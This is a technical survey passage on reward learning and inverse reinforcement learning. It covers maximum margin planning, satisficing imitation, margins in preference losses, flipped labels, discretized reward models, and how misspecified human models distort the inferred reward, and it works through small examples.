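Researchers in inverse optimisation, the wider study of inferring an objective from observed decisions, face the same problem. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, divide the field into classical methods, which require parameters that make every observed decision optimal, and data-driven methods, which penalise departures from optimality. They recommend data-driven methods when measurements are noisy, behaviour is inconsistent, or decisions depended on circumstances missing from the data. Of these three, only inconsistent behaviour is a human error.

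### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, put a price on the shortfall and varied the margin. They wanted a robot to plan routes over rough ground as an expert would, given example paths on several maps. For n examples, the problem in its simplest form is

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ ζᵢ

subject to w · μᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ w · μ(π) + Lᵢ(π) for every policy π on map i

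Here μᵢ holds the feature expectations of the i-th demonstration, and Lᵢ(π) is the margin by which it should beat policy π. The slack ζᵢ is the amount by which the demonstration may miss its margins, and C is the penalty per unit of slack. (Ratliff and colleagues write γ for C and also allow a penalty on ζᵢ squared.) The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small, so that the method cannot meet every margin simply by inflating the rewards. All-zero weights now incur a penalty, because they leave slack equal to the largest margin.

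The margin grows with distance from the demonstration. For route planning, Ratliff and colleagues set Lᵢ(π) to the number of places that π visits and the expert did not, and they got somewhat better results after smoothing the count so that paths close to the expert's got small values. The expert's path must therefore beat a path on the other side of the map by much more than it must beat one that differs in a single place. The rule uses distance as a proxy for how bad a policy is, although two distant policies can be equally good.

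Listing every policy on a map is impossible, but only the policy with the highest w · μ(π) + Lᵢ(π) matters, since it determines the slack. The margin is a sum over the places visited, so it acts like an extra reward for going where the expert did not, and an ordinary route planner can find that policy. Training repeats three steps:

1. Add the margin to the current reward on each map and plan the best route.
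2. Compare the features of that route with those of the demonstration.
3. Raise the weights of features that the demonstration has more of, lower the others, and shrink all the weights slightly.

Adding the margin makes the planner's task harder in training than in use, because places off the expert's path carry a bonus during training. If the planner still follows the expert's path despite the bonus, that path will outscore the alternatives by a clear gap once the bonus is removed.

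Ratliff and colleagues gave the learner a single example path on a satellite image, then had it plan paths in a region it had not seen. Its paths followed roads when the example had kept to the road, and stayed under trees when the example had done so. In a second experiment, they used laser measurements of terrain to compare the method with a classifier that predicted the expert's next step. The classifier was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its complete paths matched the expert's poorly. The demonstrations in these experiments showed behaviour the teacher wanted, so they did not test how the method copes with mistakes.

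Ratliff and colleagues' theory is also about imitation. They proved that if some weights meet every margin without slack, the total distance between the learner's routes and the expert's grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of maps. They describe the method as agnostic about whether a true reward function exists.

### A courier who misses a delivery

Suppose a courier cares about two features, deliveries made and quiet streets used, and we know that more of either is never worse, so the weights must be non-negative. On one map she makes two deliveries and uses one quiet street. She had two alternatives, and the penalty C is 1.

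| Policy | Deliveries, quiet streets | Required margin | Value under the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | (2, 1) | none | 0.53 |
| A | (3, 1) | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| B | (0, 3) | 1 | 0 |

Without slack, the problem has no solution. The demonstration would have to score at least 0.2 higher than A, but A differs only in having one more delivery, so the weight on deliveries would have to be −0.2 or lower.

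With one slack variable ζ shared by both comparisons, the requirements become

ζ ≥ w₁ + 0.2 (from A)

ζ ≥ 1 − 2w₁ + 2w₂ (from B)

A positive w₂ only makes the solution worse, so w₂ = 0. Raising w₁ lowers the bound from B and raises the bound from A. The larger of the two is lowest where they meet, at w₁ = 0.8/3, or about 0.27, which gives a slack of 0.47. With w = (0.27, 0), a planner chooses A. The learner does better than the courier, because A is at least as good as her own choice under any weights she could have.

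Raising the slack penalty C, even from 1 to 1,000, would not change the answer, because no non-negative weights bring the slack below 0.47.

The training loop reaches the same solution. With all weights at zero, the bonus makes B the best plan, so the first update favours deliveries over quiet streets. With a step size of 0.1 and negative weights reset to zero, w₁ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.38, 0.24 and 0.42. It then keeps moving around 0.27, rising when the planner picks B and falling when it picks A. Ratliff and colleagues proved that the weights only get near the solution if the step size is fixed, but converge to it if the step size shrinks suitably.

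The improvement on the courier came from restricting the weights to be non-negative. If the weights can take either sign, the best solution is about w = (−0.12, −0.58) with a slack of only 0.08. The demonstration then has the highest value, and the planner copies it, including the lapse. These weights fit better, but they imply that the courier dislikes both deliveries and quiet streets.

Even with the restriction, the slack doesn't show that the courier made a mistake. Perhaps the third delivery in A requires speeding, and speed is not among the features. In that case she was right to skip it, but the calculation stays the same, and the planner appears to improve on her by speeding.

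Suppose a different courier always chooses B, three quiet streets and no deliveries, although her employer cares only about deliveries. With the margin against both other policies set at 1, the requirements are 2w₂ − 2w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ − 3w₁ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy them are w = (0, 0.5), with zero slack. By the method's measure the demonstration is perfect, but a planner with these weights will look for quiet streets in every city and ignore deliveries. More demonstrations of the same kind would also fit without slack. Slack measures only behaviour that no permitted reward function can explain, and a reward function can often explain a consistent error exactly.

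### When demonstrators disagree

Random error causes a different problem, because the margin method ignores what the size of a majority reveals about the difference in reward. Suppose 60% of drivers take one route and 40% another, the required margin between the routes is 1, and each driver has her own slack variable. If the first route's reward is higher by d, with d between −1 and 1, a driver who takes it needs slack of 1 − d and a driver who takes the other needs 1 + d. When the penalty on the weights is negligible, the average slack is lowest at d = 1, and the same is true if 90% of drivers take the first route. The margin method therefore learns a gap of 1 in both cases, whereas the noisily rational model with β = 1 would learn gaps of 0.41 and 2.2.

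With three routes, it can also lose the ranking. If the shares are 40%, 30% and 30% and every margin is 1, putting the most popular route ahead reduces slack for 40% of drivers but increases it for the other 60%, so total slack is lowest when all three routes are rated equally good. Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, makes the two-route gaps depend on the shares (the gaps become 0.2 and 0.8), but the three-way tie remains.

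*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes maximum margin planning as lacking robustness to real-world noise and reports a large comparison. The data were trips people made while using navigation, and the score was the share of trips for which the predicted route exactly matched the driver's. The results below are for a group of metropolitan areas, with rewards linear in the features.

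| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed: travel time plus penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Noisily rational choice of whole routes | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Mixed method | 45.5% | 49.4% |

For driving, the margin method did no better than the hand-designed rule. The mixed method assumes noisily rational choices for a set number of steps and the single best route after that. Setting that number to zero gives maximum margin planning. The margin method's advantage is that it takes less computation, since it needs only a standard route search.

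Its deficit was smaller with a sparse linear reward function, where it scored 48.5% for driving against 49.0% to 49.3% for the other learning methods. The score also measures only how well each method predicts what drivers did, so a method could predict a habitual detour perfectly and still be wrong about what the driver wants.

### Demonstrators who settle for good enough

Jeon and colleagues derived the noisily rational model from satisficing, whereas *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) combines satisficing with margins. In its example, a novice landing a simulated spacecraft may be satisfied with any landing that isn't a crash, however slow or jerky, so her demonstration is evidence of what she accepts rather than of what is best.

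They describe each trajectory by cost features, which are quantities where less is better, such as the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. The person accepts a trajectory if its total cost is below some threshold. The learner knows neither the threshold nor how she weighs the features. But if its trajectory costs less than hers on every feature, she must accept it, as long as her total cost rises with each feature. Subdominance measures how far the learner is from this position:

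subdominance = Σₖ max(0, αₖ (cₖ(learner) − cₖ(demonstration)) + 1)

where cₖ is the amount of cost feature k. A term is zero only when the learner beats the demonstration on that feature by at least 1/αₖ, so αₖ sets the margin. Shah and colleagues proved that zero subdominance guarantees acceptance.

The first courier's case shows the difference from maximum margin planning. If each missing delivery or quiet street counts as a cost and both α's are 1, then relative to her demonstration A has a subdominance of 1, copying her has 2, and B has 3. Maximum margin planning counted A's extra delivery as a violation and chose A only because the weights were restricted, whereas subdominance counts the extra delivery as an improvement from the start.

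Training minimises subdominance directly, so it doesn't produce a reward function. The current policy generates a trajectory, the algorithm compares it with the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to lower the total subdominance. Demonstrations that the learner already beats by the margin add nothing to that total. Suppose three novices land 5, 3 and 1 metres from the pad and the margin is 1 metre. A learner that lands 2.5 metres away beats the first novice by more than the margin, so only the other two landings affect its next update on that feature. Poor demonstrations stop affecting training as the learner improves, and the algorithm doesn't need to model their noise. A variant compares short segments of behaviour, so the learner can still learn from a good approach that ends in a bad touchdown.

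Shah and colleagues tested the method on human and synthetic demonstrations in several environments. They report much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than existing imitation methods, with competitive true returns. The returns are more informative, because the method trains for something close to guaranteed acceptability. They suggest that the learner gave up little true reward to get it, but they don't show that it learned the task better.

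The method must be told which features are costs, and it cannot correct a consistent mistake about how to trade them off. The second courier makes no deliveries and uses three quiet streets. A makes three deliveries but uses only one quiet street, so neither dominates the other. With both α's fixed at 1, copying her has a subdominance of 2 and switching to A has a subdominance of 3. Training also adjusts the α's, which changes these numbers, but the learner still cannot find out from this that deliveries matter more.

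### Required gaps in preference losses

In work on preference labels, researchers use "margin" to mean three things: a gap that the loss requires, the true gap between two responses, and a band within which people cannot tell responses apart.

The required gap is closest to maximum margin planning. It adds a number m to the usual loss:

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

When a margin m is subtracted from the difference in rewards, the reward model has to score the preferred response y⁺ further above the rejected response y⁻ to reach the same loss. Meta trained the reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots this way in 2023, with a larger m for pairs where labellers reported a stronger preference. DPO with an offset, from 2024, makes the same change to the DPO loss.

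With a fixed m, the margin term widens the learned reward gap in whichever direction the labels favour, whether or not that preference is correct. In the opening example of two answers, setting m = 1 changes the gap from 1 to 1.65 for labellers with only random error, and from −0.5 to −0.89 for the length-biased labellers.

Setting the margin m by how strongly labellers state a preference adds information, but it also passes on their errors. If labellers state the strongest preferences when one answer is much longer, the loss applies the largest margins to the pairs where length has misled them most.

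### True gaps and flipped labels

The true gap is a property of the pair of responses and doesn't depend on the loss. A larger gap makes each label more reliable under the noisily rational model, but it can also make the data less useful. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show this in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* for a common way of building datasets, in which a language model writes N responses, a judge picks the best, and the developers pair it with one of the others.

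To isolate the effect of N, Pukdee and colleagues assume a judge who never errs. They also study a simpler version in which the rejected response is an independent draw from the same model. When no single response is very probable, the reward that the Bradley-Terry model learns from such data is approximately

r(y) ≈ (N − 1) log F(y) + constant

where F(y) is the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. The ranking is correct, but the size of the gaps comes from N and from the mix of responses. Between a median response and one at the 90th percentile, the learned gap is 0.59 for N = 2 and 4.1 for N = 8, whether the better response is a little better or vastly better.

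Larger gaps reduce the number of labels needed to rank a pair. But as N grows, the chosen responses cluster near the top. With N = 2, a quarter of them are worse than the median response. With N = 8, only 0.4% are, so the data contain few comparisons between mediocre and poor responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the bottleneck. Their experiments on synthetic and real preference data supported the predicted effect of sample size. If the judge favours length, the same analysis implies that the learned reward preserves the judge's ranking, including that bias.

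Small gaps also limit how well anyone can find mistaken labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a label that may have been flipped, meaning that the dataset records the opposite of the labeller's choice. Suppose the true gap d between the responses is known and a flip is as likely as not. An unflipped label contradicts the true gap with probability σ(−|d|), because of ordinary random error. A flipped label agrees with it with the same probability, because a mistaken choice followed by a flip looks correct. The best strategy is to call a label flipped when it contradicts d, and it is wrong with probability

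1/(1 + exp(|d|))

| True gap | Chance of misjudging whether a label is flipped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 1.8% |

Finding every flip in a dataset is even harder. Among 100,000 labels with a gap of 4, the best strategy misjudges about 1,800. Luo and colleagues proved that gaps slightly above log n, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 labels, are enough to classify all n labels correctly as n grows. If a fixed share of the pairs has gaps below some constant, the chance that any method classifies every label correctly falls to zero as n grows.

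The assumption of even odds matters. If only 10% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts the true gap is more likely to be an ordinary mistake than a flip unless the gap exceeds log 9, about 2.2. Below that, the best strategy is to flag nothing, which misses every flip. Several labels for the same pair would make flips easier to detect if the flips were independent.

Assuming that the true gap is known is more generous, because in practice a method such as the one Luo and colleagues propose, which gives suspect labels less weight in training, has to estimate the gap from the labels it is checking. If most labellers share a bias, the estimate has the wrong sign. Among the length-biased labellers, the 38% of labels that favour the better answer contradict the fitted reward, so they are the ones that look flipped.

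### Differences too small to notice

Under the noisily rational model, enough labels will reveal any difference in reward. With β = 1, for example, a gap of 0.1 produces a 52.5% majority. In a semiorder, which Luce proposed in 1956, three years before his choice axiom, a person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than a threshold, and is otherwise indifferent. Indifference therefore need not be transitive. Someone may be unable to taste one extra grain of sugar in her coffee, at any point from no sugar to five spoonfuls, and still have a clear preference between the first cup and the last.

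If labellers inside this band choose at random, even unlimited labels on a pair won't show which response is better, but comparisons with other responses still can. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three responses are worth 1, 0.6 and 0.3. Labellers cannot tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but they prefer the first to the third. The first must therefore be worth more than the second, because otherwise they would prefer the second to the third as well.

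A reward model has no such band. It gives almost every response its own score, so it ranks responses that people consider equally good. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026). In one example, the prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several correct answers. One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, scored −18.8.

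Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the responses to a prompt fall into a few classes of equal quality. A reward model must then rank responses from different classes correctly and score responses from the same class equally. Benchmarks mostly test the first task. A reward model can do that task perfectly and still fail the second if it adds a small bonus for something irrelevant, such as style. The ranking stays correct as long as the bonus, positive or negative, is smaller than half the gap between classes. But policy training favours higher-scoring responses, and because equally good responses differ only in the bonus, training will favour the irrelevant feature.

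Ignoring score differences below some tolerance ε is only a partial repair. Here ε is a fraction of the gap between neighbouring classes, and the bonus is assumed to be uniformly distributed over the permitted range. The reward model then ranks responses from neighbouring classes correctly, by more than the tolerance, with probability 1 − ε²/2. It treats two equally good responses as equal with probability ε(2 − ε). The average of these probabilities is highest at ε = 2/3, where they are 78% and 89%. No tolerance makes both 100%, but replacing the scores with classes does if the boundaries lie midway between the classes' average scores.

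Sorting responses into classes differs from using a semiorder because it makes indifference transitive, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, A also ties with C. Responses in the same class always count as equal, while even very similar responses count as different if a class boundary separates them. Classes suit questions with right and wrong answers better than essays, which can improve by small degrees.

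Since the true boundaries are unknown, Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's own uncertainty. They score each response many times with random parts of the network switched off, then group responses using the spread of the scores. On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, grouping reduced oversensitivity but made ranking modestly worse. In a simulation that mixed a reward for following instructions with a spurious reward for style, training on the raw scores improved style but worsened task performance, while training on the grouped scores preserved task performance. In tests on instruction following and mathematics, grouping was never significantly worse than using the raw scores and was often much better.

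The proofs require the irrelevant bonus to be small. The length-biased labellers' bonus is larger than the true gap, so a reward model fitted to their labels puts the worse answer in the higher class, and grouping the scores preserves the error. The uncertainty estimate doesn't help either when labellers share a bias, because a network trained on many such labels can score the longer answer higher with low estimated uncertainty.

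## When nearby policies differ in value or in the reward behind them

Policies that are close in behaviour are not always close in value or in other respects, although maximum margin planning and LESS both treat closeness in behaviour as a sign of such closeness. Similarly, a nearly correct human model does not always give a nearly correct reward function, although researchers often hope it will.

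### Three distances between policies

We can compare two policies by their action probabilities, by the states they visit (or the feature expectations that summarise those visits), or by their values. In a given state, the total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities, and δ is the largest such distance in any state.

Suppose a walker has to cross a narrow walkway of 100 steps, where crossing is worth 1 and falling is worth 0. One policy never slips. A second slips off with probability 1% at each step, and a walker who falls stays on the ground. The two policies' action probabilities differ by only 0.01 in any state, but a walker following the second spends an average of 37 of the 100 steps on the ground. That walker crosses with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, so the second policy has a value of 0.37, compared with 1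 for the first.

Policies can also be far apart in behaviour and equal in value. Suppose a second, identical walkway runs parallel to the first. Policies that use different walkways share no state between the start and the finish but have equal value. Two policies also have δ = 1 if they always choose different actions in a state neither ever reaches, even if their observable behaviour is identical.

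Closeness in visits or feature expectations is a better guide, because it limits the gap in value directly, as in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

### Margins and similarity based on distance

Suppose the demonstrator crosses the first walkway perfectly, and the margin over a policy is Ratliff and colleagues' count of the places it visits that the demonstrator does not. The ground below the walkway counts as one place. The careless policy visits 0.63 such places on average, so the margin over it is 0.63. The margin over a policy that crosses the parallel walkway perfectly is 100. That policy is just as good as the demonstration, yet the rule sets a margin over it about 160 times as large as the margin over a policy that usually ends in a fall.

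If these are the only two alternatives and the walkways have identical features, no weights can separate the two crossings, so the slack is 100 for any weights. This slack is also enough to satisfy the constraint for the careless policy, so setting every weight to zero minimizes the objective. The method then learns nothing from the demonstration, not even that falling is bad.

An irrelevant difference between the walkways makes the problem worse. Suppose the first has green railings and the second has red ones, and the features are the number of steps beside each colour and the number of falls. With a slack penalty of 1, the best weights are 0.5 for green, −0.5 for red and 0 for falling. They meet both margins without slack, because a walker who falls also misses some of the green railing. A planner with these weights would favour green railings elsewhere and ignore the risk of falling.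 A margin equal to the true loss in value would avoid both problems, but setting it requires the reward function that the method is meant to learn.

LESS also depends on having the right features, so it can go wrong here too. Suppose the features record a walker's position but not whether she fell, and only the first walkway is open at the sides. A fall at the last step then looks almost identical to a successful crossing, so LESS splits weight between the two, while a crossing of the enclosed walkway keeps its full weight. If people use both walkways equally often because they are equally good, LESS with β = 1 infers that crossing the open one has a reward higher by log 2, or about 0.69.

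### How much value a small difference in behaviour can cost

A small δ does limit the difference in value, though often weakly. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Run the two policies side by side, and arrange the chance events so that they choose the same action as often as possible. In any state, they then choose differently with probability at most δ. Until they first choose differently, they are in the same state and collect the same rewards. The probability that they have differed by action number t + 1 is at most (t + 1)δ, and after that their rewards at each step can differ by at most 1. Adding up the discounted differences gives

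value gap ≤ δ(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ)²

Returns range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound and the whole range are both 100, so the bound rules nothing out. Using the exact probability 1 − (1 − δ)^(t+1) in place of (t + 1)δ gives a sharper bound:

value gap ≤ δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ))

| δ | γ | Simple bound as a share of the range | Sharper bound as a share of the range |
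|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 1,000% | 91% |

The sharper bound holds with equality for an endless walkway where each safe step earns 1 and a walker who slips earns nothing from then on. No better bound is therefore possible without more information about the task.

The bound is useful when δ is much smaller than 1 − γ, so that the policies rarely differ within the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that matter most. For a chatbot whose action is a whole response, the value gap is at most δ, whatever γ is. But a language model writes its response piece by piece, so if two models differ by 1% at each word, their probabilities for a complete 300-word response can differ by as much as 95%.

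The bound on the gap is also tighter when mistakes are known to be reversible. If any single wrong action lowers the total return by at most k units, the gap is at most δk/(1 − γ). For a walker who loses 5 units by having to climb back up, with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5 out of a possible 100.

### Which wrong human models still give the right reward

These bounds apply to every reward function in the permitted range, including the unknown true one. Someone who only aims to imitate a demonstrator can therefore use them without knowing her true reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitation from trying to understand a person's preferences, which requires the correct reward function.

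Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed human model and how people really choose, affects the inferred reward. They treat a human model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The demonstrator has a true reward function r* and follows the policy g(r*), where g describes how she really behaves. The learner assumes a different function f. It observes her policy exactly, as if from unlimited data, and infers a reward function r̂ such that f(r̂) = g(r*). The assumed model is robust to the mismatch if every such r̂ is equivalent to r*. They also require that the learner would infer a reward function equivalent to r* if f were correct, and that f can produce every policy the demonstrator might follow.

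They use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, r̂ and r* must have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions give the same ranking in an environment exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying the reward by a positive constant
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ
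- redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward

They then worked out which mismatches three standard human models are robust to. The noisily rational model in their analysis assumes that the demonstrator expects to act perfectly after the current step, whereas the maximal causal entropy model includes an entropy bonus for future choices, weighted by α. The optimality model assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes.

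| Assumed human model | Correct optimal policies if | Correct ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | every action has some probability and, in every state, the best actions are the most probable | the demonstrator is noisily rational, with any β |
| Maximal causal entropy | she behaves as the model predicts for some reward function with the same optimal policies as hers | she follows the model, with any α |
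| Optimality | the model is exactly right and she uses every optimal action | never |

The noisily rational model is the most tolerant. The careless walker slips with probability 1% wherever she is, however bad a fall would be. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers a gap of log(99)/β (4.6 at β = 1) between stepping and slipping at every point on the walkway. The gap may be the wrong size, but the learned reward function still favours staying on the walkway, so the learner infers the right goal even though the walker's policy has poor value.

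The condition has to hold in every state. If a demonstrator habitually takes the wrong turn at one junction, the guarantee fails. It can also fail if she follows the causal entropy model, the other standard version of noisy rationality. Suppose she can take a single road or go to a crossroads with ten equally good roads, each worth 1 unit less than the single road. With β = 1 and the matching entropy bonus, having ten options is worth 2.3 units to her, so she goes to the crossroads 3.7 times as often as she takes the single road. A learner that assumes she will act perfectly afterwards infers that the crossroads is better by 1.3 units.

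A wrong β does no harm under either standard, because it only rescales the learned reward. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy, but feedback was scarce in Ghosal and colleagues' tests, so fitting β helped there.

The optimality model fails the stronger standard even when it is correct, because reward functions that rank policies differently can share an optimal policy. For example, two reward functions can both make the motorway the best route but rank two side roads differently.

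### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

A human model also includes a discount factor and the environment's dynamics, the probabilities of where each action leads. Skalse and Abate proved that a mistake in either one removes the guarantee for all three models, even under the weaker standard. For the discount factor, the proof requires only that actions affect what happens next in at least one state.

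The cause is the ambiguity that potential shaping leaves. Suppose the demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99. Under the learner's assumption, adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward never changes behaviour, so the data cannot determine Φ. With the true discount factor, the same addition is equal to

0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + 0.01Φ(s′)

The first two terms are still harmless, but the last is a bonus for entering state s′. If Φ is 1,000 in one state and zero elsewhere, a policy earns an extra 10 units each time it enters that state. A learned reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly could therefore reward going there more than anything the demonstrator cares about.

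Redistribution has the same effect when the learner's model of the dynamics is wrong. Suppose an action leads left 51% of the time and right 49% of the time, but the learner assumes both are equally likely. Adding 1,000 to the reward for arriving on the left and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for arriving on the right leaves the action's average reward unchanged under the learner's assumption, but actually raises it by 20.

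These examples need very large additions to the reward, and an algorithm that favours small or simple reward functions would probably not choose such rewards. The theorem covers every reward function consistent with the data because Skalse and Abate made no assumption about which one the algorithm returns. They point out that limiting the candidate reward functions can remove the counterexamples. For instance, if the reward is known to be zero for all transitions except one, a wrong discount factor no longer prevents the learner from finding the right optimal policies, but only because the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal in that case. Requiring the reward to depend only on the current state and action is less effective, because shaping and redistribution together can still produce an allowed reward function for any choice of Φ.

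In their 2023 analysis, Skalse and Abate also treated any difference in optimal policies, however small, as a failure. They expected a slightly wrong discount factor to lead to similar policies, but left the question for later work.

### Opposite rewards behind similar behaviour

A year later, Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) replaced the two standards with a distance between reward functions, called a STARC metric. For each reward function, the metric takes the version with the smallest Euclidean size among all those that differ only by shaping and redistribution, then divides it by its size so that scale no longer matters. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

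The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance also limits how much value someone could lose by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. Euclidean distance has neither property. Doubling a reward function moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies, and a reward function with very small values is close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

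Suppose three answers to one prompt are worth 2, 1 and 0. The first step in computing the STARC distance here amounts to subtracting the average, which leaves 1, 0 and −1. A learned reward function that swaps the values of the second and third answers becomes 1, −1 and 0 after the same step. The STARC distance between the two reward functions is exactly 0.5, although they agree on the best answer. Swapping the values of the first and second answers instead gives the same distance, but the reward functions then disagree on the best answer.

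Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. By their formula, reward functions 0.5 apart are at an angle of 60 degrees and orthogonal ones are 0.71 apart, although they describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated. The result is still severe, because the guarantee does not improve as the learner's discount factor approaches the true one. The true discount factor is also hard to find, because studies of how fast people discount future rewards give a fairly wide range of estimates.

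Skalse and Abate also considered demonstrators whose policy differs slightly, for any reason, from the one the model predicts. A human model can then keep the error in the inferred reward within ε only if reward functions more than ε apart always produce policies more than some fixed distance apart. Otherwise a small change in behaviour could make one reward function look like a distant one. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward produce small changes in the policy, as they do in both the noisily rational and causal entropy models. Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous human model meets the condition for any ε below 1 when policies are compared by their action probabilities.

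For example, suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 is choosing between two answers and thinks A is better than B by 0.01. She chooses A with probability 0.5025, while someone with the opposite preference chooses it with probability 0.4975. Their reward functions are as far apart as possible, at a STARC distance of 1, but their policies differ by only half a percentage point. A slight habit of picking the first answer shown could turn one policy into the other. Even without such a habit, it would take about 40,000 choices to reduce the standard error to 0.0025, which is how far either person is from an even split.

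A reversed preference of 0.01 may not be harmless, because the same choices could come from someone with β = 0.01 who thinks A is better by a whole unit but chooses almost at random.

Fixing the overall size of the reward function does not solve the problem, because most of that size can come from potential shaping, which does not affect behaviour. The part that does affect behaviour can still be tiny. Skalse and Abate conclude that their results are a serious challenge to inferring preferences from behaviour, and advise examining learned reward functions carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data.

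### When reward error shrinks with model error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward function by a list of parameters θ and measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. They chose this over a measure of performance because people often want to use a learned reward function in new environments, some of which would magnify even a small error in θ. They measure error in the human model as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the one the model predicts.

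They begin with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any dataset, they construct a demonstrator whose policy is as close to the model as desired, in every state and for every θ. The demonstrator's most probable action in each observed state is the one in the dataset, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters θ is more than half its largest possible value.

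In their example, actions and a single parameter θ both range from 0 to 1. Low actions earn more when θ is near 0, and high actions do when it is near 1. The demonstrator follows the noisily rational model, except that if her θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around one particular point. Suppose the point is 0.9 and the interval is a trillionth of the range wide. Her probability of choosing an action in the interval is still only about 0.1%, and the divergence from the model is about 0.02. If she chooses 0.9, the correct inference is that θ is almost 0, because that action is so likely only when θ is below 0.001. The noisily rational model instead implies that θ is close to 1.

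Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice. The construction places the bias at exactly the actions in the dataset. Each of those actions is the demonstrator's most probable one, but she would almost always do something else.

Their positive result rests on two assumptions. The data must single out one best θ under the demonstrator's true policy. And both the true policy and the assumed model must be strongly log-concave in θ, so that the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. The average squared error in θ is then at most

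(2/c) × KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)

where the divergence is an average over the states the demonstrator visits, with θ at its true value.

With unlimited data, the inferred θ is the one that gives the data the highest average log-probability under the assumed model. That average can exceed the one under the true θ by at most the divergence, because no model predicts the data better than the true probabilities do. If the true θ is a distance d from the inferred θ, the curvature makes the average log-probability under the true θ at least (c/2)d² lower. So (c/2)d² is at most the divergence.

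The multiplier on the divergence depends heavily on c. In the Bradley-Terry model, the curvature at a gap θ between two answers is σ(θ)σ(−θ), the product of the two choice probabilities. If the gap is known to lie between −1 and 1, c is 0.197 and the divergence is multiplied by about 10. If the gap could be anywhere between −5 and 5, c is 0.0066 and the multiplier is about 300. The multiplier is larger for the wider range because choices between answers of very different quality are so predictable that they reveal little about the exact gap.

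A bound of this kind can also hold when the learned preference is backwards. In the opening example with length-biased labellers, the true gap is 1, but a reward model learns −0.5. The divergence between the labellers' choices and the model's prediction is 0.27, so with c = 0.197 the squared error is at most 2.8, and its actual value is 2.25. The theorem guarantees that the error will shrink as the human model improves, but not that it is small for the current human model.

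Hong and colleagues apply the result to two kinds of bias. If the demonstrator misjudges where actions lead, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of her misjudgement. If she discounts the future differently from the learner's assumption, it is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward in absolute terms, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the two discount factors. This is linear in the mistake but very loose over long horizons. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 500. The divergence between always taking one of five actions and choosing among them at random is only 1.6. The tests are therefore more informative than these formulas about how large the errors are likely to be.

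In the first tests, simulated demonstrators moved around three small grids containing a goal, lava and a waypoint. The waypoint was worth 1, and the unknown θ was the value of the goal. A move went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated that risk and others were too short-sighted. In both cases, the error in θ grew at most linearly with the divergence. The researchers found the same pattern in a spacecraft-landing game, where θ was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The demonstrators in that game either misjudged the effect of engine power or were still learning to play.

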